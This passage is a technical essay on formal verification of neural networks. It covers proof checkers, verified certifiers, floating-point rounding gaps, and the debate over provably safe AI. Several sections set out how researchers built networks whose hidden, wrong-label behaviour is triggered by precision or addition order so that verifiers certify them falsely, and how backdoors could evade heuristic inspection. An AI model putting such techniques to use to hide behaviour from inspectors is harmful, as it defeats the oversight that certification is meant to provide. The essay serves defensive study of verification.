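The main obstacle is the size of the proof tree, which grows with the number of splits. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that this number can be exponential in the number of units. A better encoding is unlikely to avoid this in general because, as Isac and colleagues point out, short proofs for every true property would imply NP = coNP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

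Proof checking also currently covers too few networks. Marabou can produce proofs for several piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU, but its false proofs in 2023 concerned vision transformers, which contain other kinds of operations. The checker must also start with the right equations. If it takes them from a program that misreads the stride of a pooling layer, it will accept a valid proof about the wrong network.

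Users also have to trust the checker. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the checker for Marabou's proofs is itself part of Marabou. They favour writing checkers in functional programming languages, which make it easier to calculate precisely and to prove that the checker is sound. Such a proof is much more realistic for a small checker than for a whole verifier full of optimised code. The organisers of VNN-COMP hope to require proofs for all claims that a property is true, but describe this as a longer-term goal.

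### Verified certifiers

The whole program can be verified if the method is simpler. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes such a program for fully connected ReLU networks. It uses a *Lipschitz bound*, a limit on how much an output can change for each unit of distance that the input moves, instead of computing bounds for each region. If the top class's score leads another's by 0.5, and the difference between the two scores changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the other class can't overtake it within a distance of 0.25.

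The program computes the Lipschitz bounds once and then uses them to check each output. Its developers proved both stages correct in Dafny, a system that checks code against a formal statement of what the code must do. Users still have to trust Dafny and that formal statement. The method also loses precision because a Lipschitz bound has to hold for every input, including those where the network changes fastest. It therefore works best for networks trained to keep these bounds small, and the developers based their design on such a training method.

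*TorchLean* (2026) takes a broader approach, using Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small central program checks every proof. The developer defines the network once, and the specification, the running program and the verification all refer to that definition. This should prevent the verifier and the network from using different strides for the same layer. Other programs can still do the computationally intensive search for a certificate, but Lean checks the result against the definition before accepting it. The fast numerical routines that execute the network remain outside the proof, so users have to trust that they compute the function the developer defined.

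## Does a proof about real numbers hold for the network that runs?

A verifier with sound rules and correct code can still certify a network that breaks its requirement when it runs. The proof is usually about the *theoretical network*, the function over real numbers that the weights define. A product runs the *deployed network*, a floating-point computation that rounds the result of nearly every step. The two outputs normally agree to several digits, but one network can meet a requirement that the other breaks.

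### Rounding and the order of addition

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant binary digits. Single precision, the standard format in machine-learning libraries, keeps 24 of these digits, and double precision keeps 53. If a result needs more digits, the computer rounds it to the nearest number the format can represent.

In real arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1. In single precision, the numbers just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) are 2 apart, so the computer rounds 16,777,217 back to 16,777,216, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. Double precision can represent 16,777,217 exactly and gives 1.

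Single precision also gives 1 if the computer subtracts first, because (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 needs no rounding. The result can therefore depend on the order of the additions. A unit in a network often adds hundreds of terms, and parallel hardware splits them into partial sums in whatever way is fastest. There are 34,459,425 ways to group even ten numbers into pairwise additions, and these may round differently.

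An error as large as 1 requires huge terms that cancel. In the network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, rounding in single precision changes the output by at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. The requirement y > 0 holds with a margin of 0.5, so rounding can't break it.

Rounding can matter when there is almost no margin. If x lies in [2⁻³⁰, 1], the network satisfies y < 1.5 in real arithmetic, because y is at most 1.5 − 2⁻³⁰. But single precision rounds 1.5 − 2⁻³⁰ to 1.5, so the deployed network violates the requirement at x = 2⁻³⁰.

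### Rounding outwards

Verifiers also compute with floating-point numbers, and ordinary rounding can push a lower bound up or an upper bound down. The bounds may then exclude a value that the theoretical network produces, which breaks the induction behind soundness. The remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If ↓ and ↑ stand for these two roundings, the addition rule becomes

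a + b lies in [↓(l + l′), ↑(u + u′)]

The multiplication rules change in the same way, but ReLU needs no rounding. If a constant has no exact binary floating-point value, such as 0.1, the verifier has to enclose it between two neighbouring floating-point numbers. It must also round the edges of the input region outwards, or it may leave out some inputs.

Outward rounding never makes a box smaller, so the induction still works. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision, the first step gives [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2] and the second gives [0, 2], which contains the true value of 1. If the requirement is y < 1.5 and the upper bound rounds up to 1.5, the verdict is unknown. Outward rounding can therefore lose proofs, but it can't produce a false proof about the theoretical network.

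*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports that some verifiers, including DeepPoly, round outwards, but most methods of bounding a network don't account for rounding. One reason is that fast verifiers get their speed from matrix-multiplication routines on graphics processors, and PyTorch, the library many of them use, doesn't let a program choose the direction of rounding.

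In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) tested the verifier PyRAT on nine problems, with a limit of five minutes each. PyRAT rounds outwards on ordinary processors but not on graphics processors. The version with outward rounding solved one problem, partly because switching the processor's rounding direction so often takes time. The version without it was faster but gave two wrong answers.

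### Exploiting rounding errors

Jia and Rinard considered two kinds of attacker. The first can choose the inputs but can't change the network. To test this case, they trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the problem to the optimiser Gurobi. They then looked for pictures that the deployed network misclassified even though they lay within a region MIPVerify had certified around the original picture.

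They first adjusted the brightness of each picture until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, and then searched for a nearby picture on which rounding tipped the decision. Since rounding depends on the software, they repeated the search for five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. They used 32 pictures from each dataset, which made 320 cases, and found counterexamples in 82:

| Implementation | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
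|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, cuDNN library | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method rearranges a convolution so that it needs fewer multiplications. It is faster than the others but makes larger rounding errors, and it accounts for 32 of the 82 counterexamples.

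CROWN, an incomplete verifier, did better here because its loose bounds left a safety margin. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the versions with adjusted brightness. MIPVerify certified every image in both sets.

The second attacker can also choose the network's design and weights. CROWN failed against this attacker too, certifying a network for which Jia and Rinard found counterexamples under all five implementations. CROWN had merged some layers before bounding them, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but changes the rounding. The affected scores were tiny, but Jia and Rinard point out that an attacker could scale them up to look ordinary.

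*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) also assumes that the attacker designs the network and submits it for verification. Both the network and MIPVerify used double precision, so the attack relied only on a difference in the order of addition. The attacker can control that order in the product, while the verifier's optimiser rearranges its calculations in ways that outsiders can't easily predict. The team tested 8,500 variants of a small network, each with three optimisers. Every variant had counterexamples, and MIPVerify missed them in every run.

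They then hid the same kind of behaviour in a digit classifier. A small change to the picture, well within the permitted region, made the network give the wrong label. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test pictures were misclassified or had counterexamples, the same as for the unmodified network, but the correct figure for the modified network was 100%.

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues suggest randomly changing every weight by a tiny proportion before verification. Changes of up to one part in a billion did not affect the classifier's accuracy, and they disabled the hidden behaviour about half the time. In a case where the behaviour survived, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of the test pictures. An inspector could therefore approve the altered copy instead of the original. The defence works against this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible.

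### Sound for the theoretical network only

In Zombori and colleagues' attack, rounding in MIPVerify's own calculations made its results wrong even for the theoretical network. Outward rounding would prevent this. Jia and Rinard's first experiment also exploited rounding in the deployed network, which MIPVerify doesn't model. Szász and colleagues showed that this second problem remains even when the verifier's bounds are correct for the theoretical network. They built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave under particular deployment conditions.

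The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is enough to show how this is possible. Suppose the deployed network computes it in single precision, starting with 2²⁴ + 1, and gets 0. The verifier rounds outwards but may use a different order or precision:

| Verifier's calculation | Interval | Contains the real value, 1? | Contains the deployed value, 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 first | [0, 2] | yes | yes |
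| Single precision, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ first | [1, 1] | yes | no |
| Double precision, any order | [1, 1] | yes | no |

All three intervals are sound for the theoretical network. If the requirement is that the sum exceeds 0.5, the second and third calculations prove it, but the deployed network violates it. More precision in the verifier doesn't help, because the narrower interval is the one that leaves out 0.

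The verifier is again sound for the deployed network if the network's order of operations is known and fixed, and the verifier follows it in the same precision. Suppose the deployed network adds a and b, where a ≥ l and b ≥ l′. Then a + b ≥ l + l′. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the rounded value of a + b is at least ↓(l + l′), the verifier's lower bound. The upper bound works the same way, and the induction extends the result to the whole network.

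The verifier can also use a coarser format than the network. Every single-precision number is a double-precision number too, so bounds that a verifier rounds outwards in single precision also hold for a network that runs in double precision with the same order of operations. The reverse isn't true, as the third row of the table shows.

Szász and colleagues tested networks whose hidden behaviour depended on either the precision or the order of operations. The networks scored 98.11% in some environments and 0.11% in others. The lower score is far below chance, so the hidden behaviour was designed to replace correct labels with wrong ones.

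The team ran ten verifier configurations on these networks. All ten missed the behaviour that depended on precision. They also missed the hardest version of the behaviour that depended on order, though all ten caught its easiest version. Bounds for the theoretical network can include the deviating value, as the interval [0, 2] does, but they are not guaranteed to.

### The implementation gap

Following the deployed network's calculations is hard because developers often don't know what they are. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro et al.) describes an *implementation gap* between the network a verifier analyses and the program that runs. Developers usually convert a network to ONNX, a standard file format, before verifying it. Most publications then assume that the guarantee for the converted file also covers the original program.

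An ONNX file lists operations such as convolutions but not the order of the additions within them. The software that runs the network sets that order, which may change from one run to the next. On a graphics processor, the software may switch between several convolution methods, including Winograd, depending on the workload. It may also fuse neighbouring layers to save time. Standard mathematical libraries differ in how they round functions such as exponentials.

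As evidence that such differences matter, Cordeiro and colleagues cite one study in which repeating a training run on another platform changed the accuracy by 2.9%, and another in which a whole image-recognition pipeline varied by 6%. Neither figure isolates the effect of rounding in a finished network, because the first includes differences that build up during training and the second includes camera noise.

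A verifier that reasons about real numbers may also report a counterexample on which the deployed network behaves correctly. Researchers have seen this on some of the competition's benchmarks. Running the deployed network on the input reveals the error.

In principle, a developer could verify the program itself, including every library it uses, with tools made for ordinary software. Cordeiro and colleagues report that these tools struggle with the size and complexity of neural network code. Automated testing works better on such code, but it can't prove that a requirement holds.

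### Networks built to deceive

One objection is that, except in Jia and Rinard's first experiment, researchers had to design the networks that the verifiers wrongly certified. Training is unlikely to produce enormous terms that cancel exactly, and it tends to produce networks that tolerate small errors. When Zombori and colleagues randomly changed every weight of the unmodified digit classifier by up to 0.1%, its accuracy fell from 98.11% to 98.10%, and the verifier's error figure moved from 4.38% to 4.37%. By comparison, a single rounding in single precision changes a number by at most about 0.000006%.

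The objection is reasonable for developers who verify their own networks. Jia and Rinard found false proofs for normally trained networks, but only after adjusting the images until the proofs had almost no margin. The largest margin that rounding overcame was 0.00032. For these developers, an ordinary bug in the verifier is probably a bigger risk than rounding.

A proof about the theoretical network gives much weaker assurance when someone else supplies the network. Zombori and colleagues expect that authorities may one day use verifiers to certify AI systems, which would give a supplier with something to hide a reason to build a deceptive network. Soundness is supposed to protect the inspector however the supplier chose the weights, and a proof about the theoretical network doesn't offer that protection.

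Numerical problems can also occur without an attacker. Jia and Rinard mention that other researchers had seen Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally give wrong results on large benchmarks, and that MIPVerify had returned "not a number" on networks with some of their weights removed.

They therefore warn against simple safety margins, such as proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for ε = 0.09999. This margin may be enough for many networks, but it does not guarantee robustness unless someone has shown that the numerical errors are smaller.

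### Fixing the environment or allowing for all of them

The most direct way to apply Szász and colleagues' condition is to fix the hardware, the software and the order of operations, and have the verifier follow them. PyTorch has settings that fix the choice of algorithm, and tools such as FPRev can work out the order in which a system adds numbers. But according to *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural network computations across different hardware, removing the variation between runs reduces performance considerably and takes considerable engineering effort. The proof also covers only that environment, so a new one is needed if the network moves to another processor or a library update changes the order of operations.

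A verifier could instead allow for every order at once. Standard error analysis shows that adding n single-precision numbers, in any order, gives an error of at most

(n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (sum of their absolute values)

provided no partial sum becomes too large for the format. For 784 terms whose absolute values add up to 32, the error is at most 0.0015. The verifier would widen each unit's interval by this amount, plus a similar allowance for rounding in the multiplications. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the allowance is about 4, which gives an interval of roughly [−3, 5]. A network with huge cancelling terms would then get the verdict "unknown" instead of a false proof.

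This allowance loosens the bounds, and later layers widen them further. It also assumes that the software adds the terms directly. The Winograd method calculates other combinations first, so it needs its own error bound. Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover, and suggest research into a general framework for different implementations.

### Replacing floating-point numbers with integers

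Fixed-point arithmetic avoids most of these problems by representing every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256. The computer then adds integers, and integer addition gives the same result in every order unless the total is too large to store. With 8-bit weights and activations, each product is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit integer can store the sum of more than 100,000 products.

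Developers convert many networks to 8-bit integers to save memory and time, which is called *quantisation*. This changes the function the network computes, so a proof about the original network doesn't carry over. The verifier has to analyse the integer network, including the rounding that brings each total back to 8 bits. Interval analysis can handle this rounding easily by applying it to both ends of each interval.

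Exact methods need more adaptation. Cordeiro and colleagues note that integers require different representations from the real numbers that mainstream verifiers use. Existing methods for quantised networks rely on integer programming or on solvers that reason about individual bits. Jia and Rinard add that researchers have paid much less attention to training and verifying robust quantised networks than real-valued ones.

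They also describe a way to get exact results from floating-point hardware. If all activations are multiples of one step and all weights are multiples of another, then every exact sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. If that product is 0.01 and the hardware's error is always below 0.005, then rounding an output of 3.1402 to the nearest multiple gives the exact sum, 3.14. The method requires a reliable limit on the error, but the limit can be very loose if the steps are large enough.

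### Constraint solving with directed rounding

Tsao and Talbot took a different approach with JET, a solver they presented at the LogicNN workshop in July 2026. JET treats the network and the negated requirement as constraints and searches for an input that satisfies them all. It narrows intervals forwards and backwards through the network, as in the earlier proof by contradiction, and rounds every bound outwards. If this doesn't determine whether such an input exists, JET tests the midpoint of the input box and then splits the box in two. JET runs on graphics processors, where PyRAT lacks outward rounding.

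Tsao and Talbot tested PyRAT on nine problems from the competition's benchmark of networks built from logical formulas. JET found counterexamples for two and ran out of time on the other seven. It gave no wrong answers, but it proved nothing, so the test gives no evidence about whether its proofs are sound. Tsao and Talbot call the results preliminary and plan to replace plain intervals with descriptions that keep relations between units.

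The other verifiers' results are more informative. With its attacks switched off, α,β-CROWN reported proofs on two problems for which NeuralSAT, Marabou and JET all found counterexamples. It had answered every problem in this benchmark correctly in the 2025 competition, with different settings and its attacks switched on. Tsao and Talbot see the wrong answers as a sign of rounding errors. That is plausible, but they don't report a test that would distinguish a rounding error from an ordinary bug.

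Their example of an error in Gurobi is also less serious than it may appear. On a set of equations with sines and cosines, Gurobi's solution lay less than 10⁻¹³ outside the range that an interval solver had guaranteed. This shows that Gurobi's answers aren't exact, but it doesn't show that Gurobi would miss a counterexample.

Some verifiers handle floating-point errors by rounding outwards. Tsao and Talbot cite such verifiers, so their claim that nobody has yet proposed a solution to floating-point errors in verifiers is too strong. Work has also begun on floating-point errors in the deployed network, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

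JET's guarantee applies to the theoretical network, and its backward steps make the guarantee harder to extend to the deployed one. If x = y + z, the backward step computes y = x − z, which is correct for real numbers but not for rounded sums. In single precision, y = 1 and z = 2²⁴ give x = 2²⁴, so the backward step gives y = 0 and discards the actual value. To prevent this, JET would have to follow the deployed network's order of operations and also allow for every y for which y + z rounds to x.

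## Can interval proofs say anything useful about large models?

Some AI safety researchers want proofs about systems far larger and more capable than the networks in the verification competitions. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that the only path to safe and controlled artificial general intelligence is to build systems that provably meet human requirements. They expect advanced AI to make such proofs feasible soon. Critics doubt that anyone can compute useful bounds for large networks, and part of this dispute is about intervals.

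### The exchange about intervals

In August 2024, Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro published *Provably Safe AI*, a list of research projects, on the forum LessWrong. One project was a library of machine-learning methods with provable bounds on their behaviour. Zac Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would build one with non-trivial bounds, because graphics processors don't always give the same result twice and floating-point formats vary.

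Omohundro declined to bet but saw no obstacle in principle. He replied that a proof can work with a set guaranteed to contain the hardware's actual behaviour, so it doesn't have to predict that behaviour exactly. He suggested intervals as a simple kind of set to use.

Another commenter objected that this would fail for models people actually use, such as Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and 8-bit arithmetic, because the intervals would become too wide to exclude anything. According to this commenter, the intervals become that wide even with tiny models on toy tasks, where the cause is small imperfections, rather than rounding, in how the weights carry out their algorithm.

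Omohundro agreed that intervals can become much too wide and gave x − x as an example. He considered this an implementation detail, since other methods track correlations, branch and bound reduces the error, and AI theorem provers could find the true bounds. The commenter answered that tracking all the correlations takes exponential time, and that even a perfect prover can't prove a false statement. The commenter also argued that an adversary who could choose the order in which the hardware adds numbers could make a large model do dangerous things. Nobody in the exchange tested this on a large model, and the networks in the previous section that misbehaved this way had been built to do so.

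The NP-completeness result only partly supports the commenter, because a particular network may still have a short proof. Researchers have looked for such proofs about a very small transformer, the type of network used in modern language models.

### Shorter proofs for a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer with about 8,300 weights to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, and these copies averaged 99.92% accuracy.

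Their proofs give a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. A bound of 70% means the model is right on at least 70% of those inputs, though the proof may not identify which ones. A robustness proof instead covers every input in a small region around one example.

The most direct proof is to run the model on every input. To find shorter proofs, the team used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out a network's learned algorithm from its weights. The transformer gives each of the four numbers a share of its *attention*, and its output depends mainly on the numbers that get the most. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so a number larger by 5 gets about 480 times as much. The model then copies the number it attends to most.

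The team wrote 102 kinds of proof that rely on this description to different degrees. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |
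| Sub-cubic, with a crude bound on one part's error | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.0003% |

The names refer to how the computation grows with the number of values an input can take, which is 64 here. The cubic proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than running every input, and its bound is only 4.6 percentage points lower.

Most of this saving comes from knowing how the model's parts combine. For example, the model is right on the input 10, 30, 50, 20 if it is right on simpler inputs that still have 50 as the largest number and 20 as the last, but contain only one other value, such as 50, 10, 10, 20 and 50, 30, 30, 20. Gross and colleagues prove this for all one-layer transformers of this kind, so the verifier never has to examine mixtures of 10 and 30. It also calculates each part's contribution once and reuses the result for many inputs.

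The sub-cubic proofs save more computation by bounding some parts of the model separately. The last number in the input influences how the model distributes its attention and also contributes to the output directly. A sub-cubic proof can assume the worst last number for the direct contribution and a different one for the attention. This is the dependency problem again, although these proofs are not plain interval analysis.

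### How understanding recovers precision

The averaging trick, which Gross and colleagues call "mean+diff", shows how knowledge of a mechanism can tighten a bound without lengthening the proof. Suppose x, y and z each lie between 0 and 1, and we want the minimum of

(x − 10y) + (10y + z)

without examining all three variables together. Bounding the brackets separately gives −10 + 0 = −10, because the first bracket is lowest at y = 1 and the second at y = 0. The true minimum is 0.

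If we know that the second bracket depends strongly on y and only weakly on z, we can split it into its average over z, which is 10y + 0.5, and the remainder, z − 0.5. Moving the average into the first bracket gives

(x + 0.5) + (z − 0.5)

and separate bounds now give 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Here the result is exact because y cancels. In the transformer, the trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%, at about the same cost.

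Another shortcut replaces a large matrix with its dominant pattern. The matrix that determines attention is a product of four weight matrices, and nearly all of it follows the rule that larger numbers get more attention. The rest looks like random noise and has almost no effect on the model's accuracy, but a proof must still bound it.

*Compact Proofs* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a talk about the same work, compares several ways to calculate how much the noise can vary within a row of the matrix, and so how far it can favour one number over another. Multiplying the matrices out and measuring the result gives about 1.8. Multiplying out only some of them takes less computation and gives 5.7. The method that takes the least computation goes through the matrices one at a time, using absolute values as interval analysis does, and gives 97. That is about 54 times the actual value, and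 errors of this size make the guaranteed accuracy worthless.

The bound also depends on how well the description fits the model. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for models with a stronger dominant pattern. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the strength of the pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors don't add up. If so, understanding the algorithm better wouldn't help with the noise. This supports the commenter's point about tiny models. The model here has only one layer, and errors that grow with depth would make the problem worse. The talk lists both this growth and the noise itself as open problems.

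The cubic proof is evidence that interval proofs can be useful for large models, because it replaces an exhaustive check with a much shorter proof and loses little accuracy. But the transformer lacks the ReLU-style layers that language models place between their attention layers, and its task is far simpler than any practical one. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method mainly as a way to grade explanations found by other means. It counts shorter proofs and tighter bounds as signs of a better explanation.

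### Presuming independence instead of the worst case

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published together with the paper, argues that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, even by accident. Ruling out an unlucky interaction means proving a lack of structure, which is notoriously hard. For example, about a tenth of the known digits of π are zeros, as expected if the digits were random, but nobody has proved that this continues.

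ARC proposes *heuristic explanations*, in which two quantities are presumed independent unless someone has pointed out a connection. The result is an estimate that may change when someone finds more structure. The presumption comes from a 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu.

Interval analysis also ignores dependencies between units, but it allows for the worst combination of their values. If 10,000 numbers each lie between −1 and 1, interval analysis bounds their sum by −10,000 and 10,000. If the numbers are independent and uniformly distributed, their sum lies between −231 and 231 more than 99.99% of the time.

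The running example shows what this costs. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and we want to know how often y ≤ 0. This happens when the two hidden units add up to at least 1.5. Each unit is 0 half the time and otherwise evenly spread between 0 and 1. If they are independent, both are positive a quarter of the time, and an eighth of those cases reach 1.5, so the estimate is 1/32. The same calculation applies if both hidden units compute ReLU(x):

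| Network | Interval lower bound on y | Estimated share with y ≤ 0 | True share with y ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | −0.5 | 3.1% | 0% |
| y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) | −0.5 | 3.1% | 12.5% |

The estimate is too high for one network and too low for the other. Including the fact that the units are never positive together, or that they are always equal, corrects the estimate in each case. Interval analysis can also be far off, but only by being too cautious. It would never certify y > 0 for the second network.

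A heuristic explanation is therefore not sound. If nobody has noticed a connection that makes failures more common, the estimate of how often they occur will be too low, and the calculation won't show the error. This matters most when someone has hidden a backdoor in the network, because an inspector might miss it. Partly for this reason, ARC expects to build the explanation during training, and it hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make the conclusions reliable.

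ARC compares explanations by adding the "surprise" that remains after an explanation to the surprise in the explanation itself, both in bits. In its worked example, a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output could have been true or false, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs, reduces the total to about 107 bits. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other reduces it to 23 bits, all in the explanation. This last explanation is a proof, but ARC doesn't expect the best explanation to be a proof in general.

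ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. It follows roughly the same steps as the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are. The result is encouraging, but the true accuracy was already known, so this was an easy test of whether such estimates can be trusted.

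The theory is also unfinished. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it can predict that its estimates for some kind of network are too low by 2 on average, it should add 2 to them. Meeting this requirement would remove the errors an estimator can predict, but not those caused by structure it hasn't detected.

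### Verifying a smaller program instead

In the forum exchange, Omohundro conceded that trying to bound transformers might not be fruitful. He proposed leaving the large model unverified and requiring it to write a program, a control policy or a simple network for the task, with a proof that the result is safe. Without such a proof, the system would not be allowed to act in a dangerous setting.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a general framework for this kind of approach. It needs a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that a powerful AI's outputs would have to pass this check before they could affect the world.

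Verifiers are already good enough for some narrow tasks. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have 13,000 parameters, and several verifiers solved every competition problem about them. If a large model designed a controller of that size, a proof about the controller would not depend on how the large model works.

The commenter thought the restriction would make AI systems "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it applied to every potentially dangerous use, even after a massive effort to improve verification. Neither side offered evidence on this point. The effect on competitiveness probably varies by task, since a collision-avoidance rule can be written as a few inequalities, but nobody knows how to specify a safe answer to an arbitrary question.

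Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection to the whole framework. He supports the research but declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he thinks safety depends on the full social and technical setting and that none of the proposed methods guarantees it. He asks how a specification for a biology lab could block dangerous work without blocking valuable research. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he adds that the world is partly unknown as well as complicated, so a proof can be correct about a model of the world that omits something important.

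Hatfield-Dodds bet a co-author of the framework $10,000 against $1,000. According to *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has formally verified that a mechanical lock design is impossible to pick mechanically and made at least three copies of the lock. If someone has, experts get until the end of 2027 to try to pick it. His opponent later put their own chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started. Hatfield-Dodds considers the lock a compact test of whether proofs can cover physical systems, though it doesn't involve intervals.

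### How large the verified networks are

The largest network with proofs in the 2025 competition was VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, and some of its problems allowed changes to only one pixel. Llama 3 is about 2,900 times as large. The largest transformers with proofs there had about 76,000 parameters, and Llama 3 is more than 5 million times as large. Researchers may have verified larger networks elsewhere, but those networks would have to be enormously larger to approach Llama 3's size.

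Memory is one practical limit on verifying large models. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split the work of α,β-CROWN between two graphics processors, using methods that developers normally use to train large models. In one method, each processor stores half of the weights and fetches the rest when needed. This reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. With this method, they proved a property of a CIFAR-100 image classifier whose weights they put at about 95 MB.

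The other method halved memory use but used interval bounds for some of the hidden units. On a small six-layer digit classifier, this moved the output bounds by as much as 792. Even partial use of intervals can therefore ruin the result on an ordinary trained network.

During branch and bound, storing only half the weights on each processor saved no memory. The verifier adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds separately for each unit and each case, so the slopes take up far more memory than the weights, about 1.5 GB compared with 1.5 MB for the digit classifier. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also ran the verifier on a vision transformer with 75,000 parameters, but they report only that the calculation matched the one on a single processor, not whether it proved the property.

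Transformers pose a further difficulty, which *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes to attention. A ReLU network multiplies its values only by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies values that both depend on the input. Attention also uses softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1, and bounding each share separately loses this constraint. Suppose two tokens (units of text, such as words) each contribute the value 5, and each share lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The weighted sum is always 5, but interval analysis gives [1, 9]. According to the paper, research on verifying transformers is still sparse, and an existing linear relaxation for the products in attention may be too loose for real-world models.

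It is also harder to specify what the verifier should prove for text. Changing a pixel slightly gives another picture, but a small box around the numbers that represent a word may contain no other word, in which case a proof for that box would cover no other sentence. A more useful property would cover all texts of a certain kind, but there are too many to check individually. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

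*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that treats the model as a black box must, in the worst case, try every input. It concludes that practical verification needs a set of inputs with a structure the verifier can exploit, such as all texts that follow a given grammar. This worst case doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the weights, and the cubic proof for the small transformer covers all 16.8 million inputs without running each one. But to write that proof, researchers first had to work out how the model finds the largest number, and nobody has a comparably complete description of a large language model.
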